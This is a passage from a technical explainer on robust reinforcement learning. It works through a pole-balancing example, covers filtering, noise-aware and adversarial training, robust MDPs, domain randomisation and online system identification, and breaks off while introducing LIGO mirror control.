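where K is the Kalman gain. The errors in the prediction and the reading are independent, so the variance of the new estimate is

(1 − K)² × 1 + K² × 0.25.

This is smallest when K = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The estimate becomes 1.2 and its variance 0.2, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading.

The filter then predicts the next state from the estimate and the push. The dynamics multiply any error by 1.1, so the variance grows by a factor of 1.21 to 0.242. At the next reading the gain is 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.25) = 0.49, and the variance drops to 0.123. As the estimate improves, each new reading gets less weight. The formula for calibrating a drifting sensor used the same kind of update, with a noise variance of 1.

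The best fixed gain for the pole is a Kalman filter in another form. With noise variance 1, the Kalman gain settles at 0.174. A policy that cancels the whole estimated lean therefore applies a push of 1.1 × 0.174 = 0.191 times the reading, which is the gain found above. The predicted state after such a push is always zero, so the policy needs no memory of past readings. If the noise is Gaussian and the starting position is uncertain, no policy can bring the long-run variance below 0.21, however much memory it has.

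Memory does help when one push cannot cancel the whole lean, or when the readings leave out part of the state. If a sensor reports only position, a controller can estimate speed from successive readings. A neural network can learn to do this without an explicit filter. Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from one step to the next. When the training readings were exact, memory did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM policy's return under the worst errors was −886, below the −660 of the policy without memory. When training included harmful errors, the LSTM policy did better in all four tasks. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, its worst-case return was 3,219, compared with 2,213 without memory.

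A designer can also build a filter into the network itself. In *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, each neuron acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones. Training sets how quickly each neuron responds.

A Kalman filter requires a model of the dynamics and the variance of the noise, and it assumes that errors are independent from step to step. If the variance is wrong, the filter gives the readings the wrong weight. Filtering also adds error when the readings are exact. In the example, a gain of 0.8 would leave a fifth of the prediction's error, for an average squared error of 0.04, whereas using the reading directly would give zero.

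### Training with noisy inputs

Another method is to add noise to the readings during training, so that the policy adapts to it. For small noise this has nearly the same effect as a penalty on sensitivity. The simplest case to derive is a network f that learns to reproduce a target action t from a reading x, with squared error as the loss. Let v be noise with mean 0 and variance σ². For small v,

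f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) v + ½ f″(x) v²,

where f′ is the slope of the network's output and f″ its curvature. Subtracting t, squaring, averaging over v and dropping terms of higher order than σ² gives

average loss ≈ (f(x) − t)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − t) f″(x).

The last term is small when the network fits well, because f(x) is then close to t. Dropping that term leaves the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared slope. Training with noise therefore favours a policy whose action changes little with the reading, and stronger noise increases the penalty on the slope.

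For a linear policy the result is exact. Suppose the target action is −c x, the policy is −k y, and the states in the data have mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is (c − k)² + σ² k², which is smallest at

k = c / (1 + σ²).

With σ² = 0.25, the trained gain is 0.8 times the target gain. This factor equals the Kalman gain in the earlier example because both are the best weighting of a noisy reading. Unlike the filter, the trained policy uses this weighting at every step.

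Reinforcement learning has no target actions, and the policy's own actions determine which states it encounters, so the derivation is only a guide. In principle the method should still work. A search over gains in a noisy simulation of the pole would find a gain of 0.191, whereas a search with exact readings would favour the faster response from a gain of 1.1. With a noise variance of 1, the average cost would be 0.21 for the lower gain and 1.21 for the higher one.

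Training with noisy readings can fail. Glossop and colleagues trained policies for the cart and pole with different levels of white noise and tested each policy at a range of levels. They used PPO and RAP, an algorithm that trains a policy against a population of adversaries that disturb it. With both algorithms, adding noise to the readings during training reduced performance to nearly zero. Policies trained without noise did best, even in noisy tests.

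By definition, the best policy for a given level of noise in the readings does at least as well at that level as any policy trained without noise, so the algorithms did not find that best policy. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the learner may be unable to learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise at the same time. Doubling the training to two million steps did not help, but they tested this with noise in the dynamics, so whether longer training would help with noisy readings remains open.

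In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) revisited this result with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, on three simulated walking and running tasks. Mild noise in the readings badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, while noise in the actions did so only at higher levels. Some loss is unavoidable because noise hides the state, which makes the task itself harder. They examined whether a loss of plasticity (a network's ability to keep learning) also contributed. At intervals during training, they gave the critic new targets and measured how much of its initial error it removed in a fixed number of updates.

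On the task of making a four-legged robot run, most policies that learned nothing useful had critics that had lost nearly all their plasticity. Such losses were more common at higher noise levels, and at the highest level the critic's value estimates also grew uncontrollably. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved the results, and helped more as the readings got noisier. On the easiest task, however, noise was associated with higher plasticity, and resets did not improve final performance. Still, the study supports the view that much of the harm from noise comes from the learning process, which a designer can change.

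Training with noise assumes that the simulated noise resembles the noise the policy encounters in use. When training succeeds, the policy is more cautious than it needs to be on exact readings. For the pole, this means the slow response of the 0.191 gain.

### Limiting the policy's sensitivity

A designer can also limit sensitivity directly, without simulating any noise. A policy π has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

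|π(y₁) − π(y₂)| ≤ L |y₁ − y₂|

holds for every pair of readings. If a reading is wrong by 0.1 and L is 2, the action can be wrong by at most 0.2. For the pole's linear policy, L is the gain k. For a neural network with standard activation functions, multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives an upper limit on L, which is why Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tracked that product.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes two ways to keep L small. A designer can choose a network structure that caps L, or add a penalty to the training loss. The structure guarantees the cap but can slow the network down when the robot is running. The penalty adds no computation then, but it encourages smoothness without guaranteeing a limit on L.

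*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations via l∞ Lipschitz Policy Networks* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy network that scores each action in a list and chooses the highest-scoring one. The network is built so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. If every input is wrong by at most ε, the best action's score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up's can rise by at most ε. The choice is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if the original gap between the two scores exceeds 2ε. With scores of 3.0 and 2.4, errors below 0.3 cannot change the action. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network on exact readings, then train the constrained network to copy its actions while widening the gaps between scores.

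*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) uses a more selective penalty. It penalises the difference between the policy's action in the actual state and its average action across all the states that could have followed the previous state and action. The policy can still respond sharply to differences that chance alone could not have produced in one step.

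Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, attribute jerky control to noise in the readings and a policy that is too steep. Their network addresses the first cause with a layer that filters the readings by frequency and the second with a layer that limits L, the policy's sensitivity, much as a classical design separates the filter from the controller. They report better noise robustness and smoother actions than earlier methods, both in simulation and on real systems.

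A tighter limit on how sharply a policy's output can change with its input usually worsens performance on exact readings. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) measured this for a linear system with a quadratic cost. As the limit rose, the policy came closer to the best possible performance on exact readings but became more sensitive to errors. Raising the limit above 0.51 had no effect, because the best policy for exact readings already satisfied it. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) found that policies with small limits withstood random noise and targeted attacks much better. It also found that more flexible network layers gave finer control over the trade-off than the common method of scaling down each layer's weights.

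A limit on L requires no assumption about how the noise is distributed, but it controls only the error in a single action, which is not enough for the pole. A limit below 0.1 would make it impossible to keep the pole up. Between 0.1 and 1.1, lowering the gain raises the worst-case cost, as the table of gains showed, because the controller takes longer to correct the effects of each wrong push, even though the push is smaller. For a system that settles by itself, such as one with a = 0.9, a lower gain reduces the harm from both random and worst-case errors.

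### Training against an adversary

The last method trains the policy against the most harmful reading errors a program can find. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalise it as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step an adversary replaces the true state s with a false reading from an allowed set, usually all readings within ε of s. The policy acts on the false reading, but the dynamics and reward still depend on s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary obeys a modified Bellman equation,

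V(s) = minimum over allowed readings of the expected value of [ r + γ V(s_next) ].

Finding the best policy is harder than finding the worst adversary. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is optimal, but with an adversary, a stochastic policy can beat every deterministic one. In a three-state example, false readings reduce the return of the policy that is best without an adversary to zero, while a policy that acts at random ignores the readings and still collects reward. Sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state.

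Zhang and colleagues therefore work with a bound. Let D be the largest difference that an allowed false reading can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the worst-case fall in value is at most

2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. Making D small therefore limits the damage. But the bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 it equals about 19,800 R D, while no fall can exceed 200 R, since every return lies between −100 R and 100 R. The bound gives information only when D is below about 0.01. It is better as a reason for reducing D than as a guarantee for a particular robot.

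Their training method reduces D with a penalty. The program runs the policy and records the states. It then searches around each state for the allowed reading that changes the action most, adds the squared change to the training loss, and updates the policy. The search has to start from a random point because the change and its slope are both zero at the true reading. Alternatively, the program can calculate an upper limit on the change over the allowed set. For the pole's linear policy, the largest change is kε, so the penalty is k²ε². Training with random noise gave a penalty of the same form, σ²k². The two penalties differ for a neural network, whose response may be steep in one direction and flat in most others.

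The penalty worked much better than putting attacks into the training data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary PPO earned a return of 3,168 with exact readings. Training with an adversary that altered half the readings cut that return to 174, and altering all of them cut it to 6. Glossop and colleagues found similar collapses with random noise. With the penalty, the policy earned 3,704 on exact readings and at least 1,224 under every attack tried, while ordinary PPO's lowest return under attack was 733.

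A stronger adversary can expose weaknesses that the penalty leaves. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is itself a decision problem, so Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning in their 2021 paper, using the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between improving the adversary against a fixed policy and improving the policy against a fixed adversary. On HalfCheetah, combining this training with the penalty and an LSTM raised the worst return found from −660 to 4,806.

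That figure is the lowest return under hundreds of trained adversaries, so the true worst case may be lower still. An earlier attack had reduced ordinary PPO's return only to 489, which made the policy look safer than it was. The choice of adversary also matters in training. *TCRL* (2026) trains policies for errors linked from one step to the next, which were the most damaging kind for the pole. It uses an extra network to estimate the worst-case loss of safety, so it does not have to build an attacker.

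Training for the worst case assumes a bound on each error but no probabilities. If the bound is too large, the policy is trained against errors that never occur. The effect on the return when readings are exact varies by task. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone cut the return by about half, while the combined method cut it by 13%, to 6,157. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 readings, the penalty raised the return from 5,271 to as much as 6,624. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty made a difficult task easier to learn.

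## Robustness to epistemic uncertainty: acting well when the system is not known

For a pole with a noisy sensor, a gain of k = 0.191 is best if a is exactly 1.1. The loop is stable only if a − k stays below 1, so at this gain the pole falls once a exceeds 1.191, which is 8% above the assumed value. The loss rises steeply before that point, from 0.21 at a = 1.1 to 0.45 at a = 1.15 and 1.7 at a = 1.18.

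To write epistemic robustness as a formula, let U be the uncertainty set, which contains every system that the evidence leaves possible, and let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π on system m. The condition is

J(π, m) ≥ c for every m in U,

where c is the lowest return the designer will accept.

Suppose tests show that a lies between 1.0 and 1.3, and the designer accepts an average cost of up to 1. The pole at a = 1.3 is the hardest to control. Gains between 0.37 and 0.93 keep its cost at or below 1, and they do the same for every smaller a in the range. If a could be as high as 1.5, no gain would be acceptable, because the lowest achievable cost is a² − 1, which exceeds 1 once a passes 1.41. The designer would then need a better sensor or a narrower range for a.

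### The average, the worst case and the bad tail

The condition may leave many policies to choose from, or none, so training programs maximise a number instead. One option is the average return over a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the systems in U:

average = mean of J(π, m) for m drawn from b.

The worst-case objective needs no probabilities and considers only the least favourable system:

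worst case = minimum of J(π, m) over m in U.

A compromise is the bad tail, also called the conditional value at risk. It averages over the fraction ε of the belief on which the policy does worst:

bad tail = mean of J(π, m) over the worst fraction ε of b.

With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case.

For example, suppose ten systems are equally likely. One policy earns 100 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, while another earns 85 on all ten. The first policy has the higher average, 90 against 85. The second does better in the worst case, 85 against 0, and on average over the worst fifth of systems (the tail with ε = 0.2), 85 against 50.

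For the pole, the worst-case gain follows from the earlier formula for the best gain. At any gain below 1.15, the value a = 1.3 makes a − k largest in size, so the designer can simply choose the best gain for that pole:

k = 1.3 − 1/1.3 = 0.531.

Its cost is 1.3² − 1 = 0.69 at a = 1.3. The table compares it with the gains that the other objectives select if every value of a from 1.0 to 1.3 is equally likely.

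| What the gain minimises | Gain | Cost at a = 1.1 | Cost at a = 1.3 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at a = 1.1 only | 0.191 | 0.21 | Unstable | Infinite |
| Average cost | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Average over the worst half | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case cost | 0.531 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Even the gain with the best average keeps every pole in the range upright, because an unstable pole has infinite long-run cost, which good results on other poles cannot offset. In most simulated tasks, however, a failure reduces the total reward by only a finite amount. A hopping robot that falls loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards, so the average may favour a policy that moves faster on most systems and falls on a few.

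### The robust Markov decision process

The theory of the worst case starts from a Markov decision process whose dynamics are known only to lie in an uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, were concerned that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. In the same year Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results for ordinary decision processes still hold if the uncertainty set has a property called rectangularity. In particular, the value function then obeys a robust Bellman equation,

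V(x) = maximum over actions of the minimum over allowed dynamics of the expected value of [ r + γ V(x_next) ].

The minimum here is over what can happen after the action, not over false readings as before.

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth nothing. A safer action always leads to a state worth 7.5. In an ordinary calculation, the risky action is worth 8, so it is the better choice. If the evidence shows only that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, the robust equation uses 0.7. The risky action is then worth 7, and the safer one is better.

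A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes shrink it a hundredfold. The extra minimum need not make this much slower. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui defined the allowed probabilities by their Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from an estimate. Their robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

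The uncertainty set can come from recorded data. An older paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. If the region contains the real system, the policy's real return cannot be lower than this worst-case return, so the designer can rely on that bound with at least 95% confidence.

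### Why rectangular sets are easy to compute with and pessimistic

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the dynamics in each state can take any of their allowed values, whatever values they take in the other states. The name comes from the rectangle, in which each coordinate can vary over its full range whatever the value of the other.

A drone flies 6 km out and 6 km back at an airspeed of 20 m/s. A steady wind of 5 m/s blows along the route, but the designer does not know in which direction. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back, so one leg takes 400 seconds and the other 240, for a total of 640 seconds in either case. A rectangular uncertainty set treats the wind on each leg as a separate unknown. Its worst case is therefore a headwind both ways, which takes 800 seconds, a quarter longer than the trip would take in the steady wind.

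The robust Bellman equation can underestimate worst-case performance when the set of possible systems is not rectangular, meaning that the dynamics in one state constrain the dynamics in another. The equation finds the worst dynamics separately for each state, and these may not all belong to any one possible system. If the set is rectangular, they always do, so the equation gives the exact worst case. Designers often enclose a non-rectangular set in a rectangular one to make the calculation possible. This gives a valid lower bound on performance, but the bound can be much too low.

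For the pole, a rectangular set adds no pessimism. An adversary that could reset *a* at every step would choose 1.3 every time, because with a gain of 0.531 that value does the most harm at every lean. A rectangular set adds pessimism only if the worst value differs between states, as it does between the drone's two legs.

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always works. Grand-Clément explains this using the classic problem of deciding whether a route through a road network can visit every town exactly once and end where it began. Suppose a traveller earns 1 at each visit to the home town, and an adversary sets the probabilities of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links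 the probabilities at different towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. The adversary tries to make visits home as rare as possible, and the lowest conceivable return requires the traveller to visit every other town exactly once between visits home. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a route exists.

Researchers have looked for ambiguity sets that exclude impossible combinations and still allow fast calculation. One kind, called s-rectangular, treats states as independent but can link the effects of different actions in the same state. The best policy may then have to be randomized. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) is a recent paper on these sets.

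Another kind of set, called r-rectangular, builds all the dynamics from a few unknown factors mixed in known proportions. For example, a few unknown floor surfaces could account for a robot's behaviour throughout a building. The original papers on these sets claimed that they were easy to compute with. Grand-Clément shows that this is true if the reward depends only on the present state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, according to a proof found by OpenAI's ChatGPT.

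### Domain randomisation

Most reinforcement learning for robots takes place in simulators with continuous states, where nobody can solve the robust Bellman equation exactly. The simplest practical method is domain randomisation. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as mass or friction. At the start of each episode (one simulated run), the program draws a value from each range, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and then updates the policy as usual. Over many episodes, training maximises the policy's average return under the chosen distribution, which acts as the belief b. Researchers have also used domain randomisation to train a controller for the mirrors of a gravitational-wave detector.

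The learned policy depends heavily on how often the program redraws the parameters. Grand-Clément proves that if the program draws new dynamics independently at every step, the expected return depends only on the average transition probabilities. The differences between systems then act as extra noise, so training does not specifically prepare a policy for a system that is difficult throughout a run.

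The pole shows the effect. If a is redrawn at every step from between 1.0 and 1.3, its mean is 1.15 and its variance 0.0075, and the long-run variance of the lean becomes

Var(x) = k² / (1 − 0.0075 − (1.15 − k)²).

This is smallest at k = 0.287. A single difficult step does little harm because easier steps soon follow. But a real pole keeps the same a, and with a gain of 0.287 every pole with a above 1.287 falls. Drawing a once per run and training for long enough would instead give a gain of 0.39, which keeps all of them upright.

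In an early demonstration, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 units. Each policy made the robot fall when the mass differed even slightly from the training value. A policy trained on masses drawn from a bell curve around 6 worked almost equally well at all masses from 3 to 9.

EPOpt trains a policy on the runs where it performs worst. In each round, it draws 240 sets of simulator parameters, runs the policy once with each, and updates the policy using only the fraction ε of runs with the lowest returns. With ε = 0.1, that is 24 runs. Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, because the policy has to find some good behaviour before it can learn from its failures. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst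 ones after that.

The hopper policies were tested on a grid of systems that differed in mass, friction, joint damping and inertia. The last column gives the 10th percentile of returns.

| Training systems | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One system with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| All sampled systems | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 |

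Training on many systems nearly doubled the mean return. Concentrating on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Concentrating on the worst twentieth instead lowered both, perhaps because each update then used only 12 runs.

EPOpt runs each system only once, so it cannot distinguish a difficult system from an unlucky run. The bad tail is defined by the average return on each system, which would take several runs per system to estimate. If a robot's runs vary greatly by chance, EPOpt would therefore penalise aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty.

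### Training against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics

Random sampling may seldom produce the combination of parameters that does the most harm. An adversary can search for it. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the dynamics as

x_next = f(x, u, d) + noise,

where d is the adversary's action. Training improves the adversary and the controller against each other, as it did with false readings. Depending on the problem, the adversary may apply forces of its own, interfere with the controller's actions or set the parameters.

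A force can stand in for a wrong parameter. Suppose the pole has a = 1.1 in the simulator, and an adversary may add a push of up to 0.2 times the current lean. The most harmful push is always away from the target:

x_next = 1.1 x + u + 0.2 x = 1.3 x + u.

Training against this adversary is the same as training on a pole with a = 1.3, so it gives the worst-case gain of 0.531. The limit on the adversary's strength defines the uncertainty set. If the limit were 0.4, the adversary could have the same effect as a pole with a = 1.5, and the best gain would be 0.833. When a is actually 1.1, that gain has a cost of 0.75, compared with 0.42 for the gain of 0.531.

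If the adversary's push is limited to a fixed 0.2, however small the lean, it acts more like a gust. It can move the pole away from the target, but it cannot make a stable loop unstable. A designer worried about a wrong value of *a* should therefore let the adversary's force grow with the lean.

### Ensembles of learned models

The 240 simulators in an EPOpt round share the same equations and differ only in their parameters. Without trustworthy equations, a program can learn the dynamics from recorded data. Disagreement among an ensemble of learned models gives a range of plausible predictions, and a policy can train on the whole range.

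Someone still has to decide which data to collect, and caution gets in the way. A policy that avoids everything unfamiliar never finds out whether the unfamiliar actions were good. Curi and colleagues address this with an algorithm called RH-UCRL, which uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try and pessimistic estimates to choose what to keep. Leaving out the adversary's action for simplicity, the plausible dynamics are

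f(x, u) = μ(x, u) + β η σ(x, u), with η between −1 and 1.

Here μ is the model's mean prediction, σ is its epistemic standard deviation, and β sets the width of the range. The optimistic estimate uses the values of η that give the highest return, and the pessimistic estimate uses those that give the lowest.

In each episode, the program selects the controller with the highest optimistic estimate against an adversary. It then selects the adversary that gives this controller the lowest pessimistic estimate. It runs both on the real system and adds the recorded data to the model. When training ends, it returns the controller with the highest pessimistic estimate among those it has tried.

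Suppose the model puts a between 1.0 and 1.2. The optimistic estimate assumes a = 1.0, where a gain close to zero has a cost near zero, so the program barely controls the pole. If a is really 1.1, the lean grows, and the program can estimate a from that growth. Once the range has narrowed to between 1.08 and 1.12, the optimistic choice is a gain of 0.154, which has a pessimistic cost of 0.35 at a = 1.12. The near-zero gain had no finite pessimistic cost, so the program would return 0.154.

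Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on swinging a pendulum upright. A method without deliberate exploration never succeeded. A method with optimism but no adversary did, though its performance dropped sharply as the disturbances grew stronger. RH-UCRL also succeeded and withstood the disturbances better.

The method allows some trials on the real system to fail, and the adversary must also act on that system. For a car's brakes, this would mean test stops on different surfaces. The mathematical guarantee also requires the true dynamics to lie within β standard deviations of the mean prediction. An ensemble whose members agree on a wrong prediction would violate this condition.

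### Why unknown dynamics call for memory

The policies discussed so far respond only to the current state or reading. A policy that also uses past events can do better, even with perfect sensors. Grand-Clément gives an example that works like a machine with two buttons. One button leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, with a reward of 0. The machine then returns to its starting state. The good button is always the same one, but which one it is is not known in advance.

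In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than press a random button each time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 2.37. A policy with memory presses a random button once, observes the result, and chooses correctly from then on. Its expected return is 4.29, close to the 4.74 it would get by choosing the good button from the start.

Ghosh and colleagues generalized this argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). They call the resulting problem an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process (epistemic POMDP). At the start of each episode, a system m is drawn from the belief that remains after training. The full state is the pair (x, m), and the policy observes x, perhaps perfectly, but never m. A task that is fully observed on any known system is therefore only partially observed when the policy doesn't know which system it is on. The expected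 return in this problem equals the average objective, so the policy with the best average will in general use its history to infer m.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, which can work well on new examples without accounting for epistemic uncertainty. A classifier answers once per picture, so its best answer is the most probable label, but a controller often gets another attempt. Suppose a robot must open a door that slides left or right with equal probability. A policy that always pulls left will never open half the doors. One that picks a direction at random each time needs two attempts on average, and one that remembers a failed first attempt and switches direction needs 1.5. Training on a single known door would teach only one direction, because the policy would never need to find out which way the door slides.

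Rajeswaran and colleagues cite work from 2003 and 2006 that treated unknown parameters as hidden parts of the state and solved the combined problem directly. They note that this approach is hard to extend to large continuous tasks. According to Grand-Clément, finding the policy with the best average return is in general intractable even with only two possible systems. In practice, a designer can approximate the solution by using domain randomisation to train a policy that has memory.

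A worst-case objective may remove the reason to learn about the system. Suppose the first button leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p may be anything from 0 to 1. At the worst value, p = 0.5, the buttons are equally good and memory cannot raise the return above 2.37. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the uncertainty set is closed and rectangular and contains every mixture of the systems in it, some policy without memory achieves the best worst case. A designer who wants a policy that adapts therefore needs a different objective, or a set that shrinks as data arrive.

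### Identifying the system during operation

Online identification narrows the set of possible systems. The controller estimates the unknown parameters from recent readings and actions, then adjusts its policy to the estimate. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this between episodes. After each run of the hopper on a target system, they used Bayes' rule to give more weight to parameters that fit the recorded motion well, then retrained the policy on the updated belief. Although the target's mass and friction were far from the initial belief, five runs were enough to produce a policy that hopped without falling, and eleven produced a good one. Learning to the same standard without a model would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

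If the program balancing the pole knew that a was 1.1, it could lower the gain from 0.531 to 0.191, which would halve the cost from 0.42 to 0.21. But good control makes a hard to measure because it keeps the lean small. The program can estimate a by subtracting the push from the next reading and dividing the result by the current reading. At a lean of 10, the error of this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.15, half the width of the range from 1.0 to 1.3. At a lean of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.015, but at a typical lean of 0.65, a single step gives almost no information about a. The program could learn a sooner by tipping the pole further, but this would increase the cost in the meantime.

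Other parameters may remain unknown until it is too late to use them. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the other accepts every size. At the start, the control policy has no information about the size of the peg or how far each command will move the arm. A few movements reveal the effect of a command, but the peg's size becomes clear only when the arm tries a box, after the policy has chosen which one to try.

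SIRSA trains a policy to be cautious only about parameters that remain uncertain. An ensemble of networks receives the initial uncertainty set and a short history of readings, actions and rewards, and each network predicts the parameters. The mean and standard deviation of these predictions define the centre and width of a new set, and the process repeats at every step. The policy also receives the current set as input. Training maximises the lower tail of the return over that set, using a critic that knows the true parameters of each training system. Once the effect of a command is clear, the set narrows for the parameters that govern it, and the policy moves the arm decisively. The set stays wide for peg size, so the policy chooses the box that accepts every peg.

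Xie and colleagues first compared identification and caution separately, on a simulated point that had to move around an obstacle. Identification alone had better worst-case performance when only the point's speed was uncertain, since the policy could determine the speed from a single step. Caution alone did better when only the obstacle's size was uncertain, since the policy could measure the size only by hitting the obstacle.

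For the peg task they built 20 new uncertainty sets, drew 50 systems from each, and recorded the lowest and the mean return.

| Policy | Lowest return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, trained on the full range | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| EPOpt variant that receives the current set | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Identification without caution | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 78.2 | 122.0 |

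SIRSA had the highest minimum return and, apart from the policy that received the true parameters, the highest mean return. On Minitaur, a four-legged robot, all the methods performed about equally well, so knowing the parameters may not have mattered much there.

SIRSA also worked when parameters changed during a run. In a version of the HalfCheetah running task, the robot's mass, friction and joint failures changed every 50 steps within a fixed set. SIRSA's return was 4,913, compared with 4,277 for identification without caution.

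These experiments used parameters that were either clear after one step or impossible to determine in time. Xie and colleagues leave open how a policy should balance caution with exploration when revealing a parameter takes several coordinated actions, as with the pole. Their training also requires a simulator that provides the true parameters, so the method cannot learn from real systems whose parameters nobody has measured.

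### Whether robust policies are too cautious

The usual objection to epistemic robustness is that it sacrifices ordinary performance to guard against systems that may not exist. Xie and colleagues argue that a policy trained on one large uncertainty set can be so conservative that it underperforms on every system. The problem is milder in the pole example, where the worst-case gain doubles the cost at a = 1.1, and widening the set from 1.3 to 1.5 raises that cost by almost 80%.

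But a designer can achieve the lower cost only by knowing that a is close to 1.1. If the evidence allows values up to 1.3, a gain of 0.191 leaves the system unstable over more than a third of the range. The hopper results also support caution. Training on a single system gave the lowest mean return when the test systems varied, and concentrating on the worst tenth of runs lowered the mean by only 5% compared with using all of them. However, two simulated robots are not enough to show that the loss is usually this small.

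Some of the evidence for excessive caution may reflect poor training instead. On HalfCheetah, EPOpt trained on the full range of parameters had a lowest return of 2,272, compared with 3,806 for a variant that received a narrower set for each test. Xie and colleagues also tested both policies on the full range, where EPOpt earned 1,516 and the variant 3,360. If EPOpt's only problem were too much caution on easy systems, it should have done well on the range it was trained for, so it had probably not found the best policy for its own training set.

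A designer can make an overly cautious policy less cautious without giving up robustness. Training on the worst fraction of possible systems, instead of only the single worst one, limits the influence of a few extreme systems. In the peg task, SIRSA did best when it trained on the worst half of the set, and training on the worst quarter made the policy too conservative. The designer can also exclude impossible cases by building physical links into the set, such as wind that blows the same way on both legs of a flight, though this may make the calculation much harder.

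Measurement is the most direct remedy for an overly cautious policy, because it narrows the set of possible systems by removing only those inconsistent with the data. Narrowing the set by assumption also makes the policy less cautious, but if the assumption excludes the real system, the policy may perform worse than the calculated worst case.

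## One controller trained for both: the mirrors of a gravitational-wave detector

Engineers can't always take the measurements that would narrow an uncertainty set. At a gravitational-wave detector, for example, measuring the mirrors takes time away from astronomy. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses laser light that bounces between mirrors to measure how passing gravitational waves change the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy trained to hold the mirrors' angle steady. The policy had to work with very noisy readings and a resonance whose frequency drifts, so its training had to account for both kinds of uncertainty.

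### Holding a mirror still without shaking it

Each mirror hangs from a chain of pendulums, which filter out most ground vibration above 10 Hz. Below about 3 Hz the ground still moves the mirror, so a controller measures the mirror's angle and twists the stage above it with electromagnets. The laser makes this harder because about 300 kW of light circulates in each arm, and its pressure turns a mirror whenever the beam lands off-centre. The policy controls a motion called common hard pitch, in which the mirrors of both arms tilt up or down and the light acts as a stiff spring. This motion has an unstable resonance at about 2.3 Hz, so without a controller the mirrors would swing more and more widely.

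The sensor works well up to a few hertz. Between 10 and 30 Hz, where astronomers hope to observe heavier black holes and get earlier warning of colliding neutron stars, its noise is orders of magnitude larger than the actual tilt. A controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirror, and the shaking can drown out a gravitational wave. The resulting change in the measured length is

ΔL = y θ,

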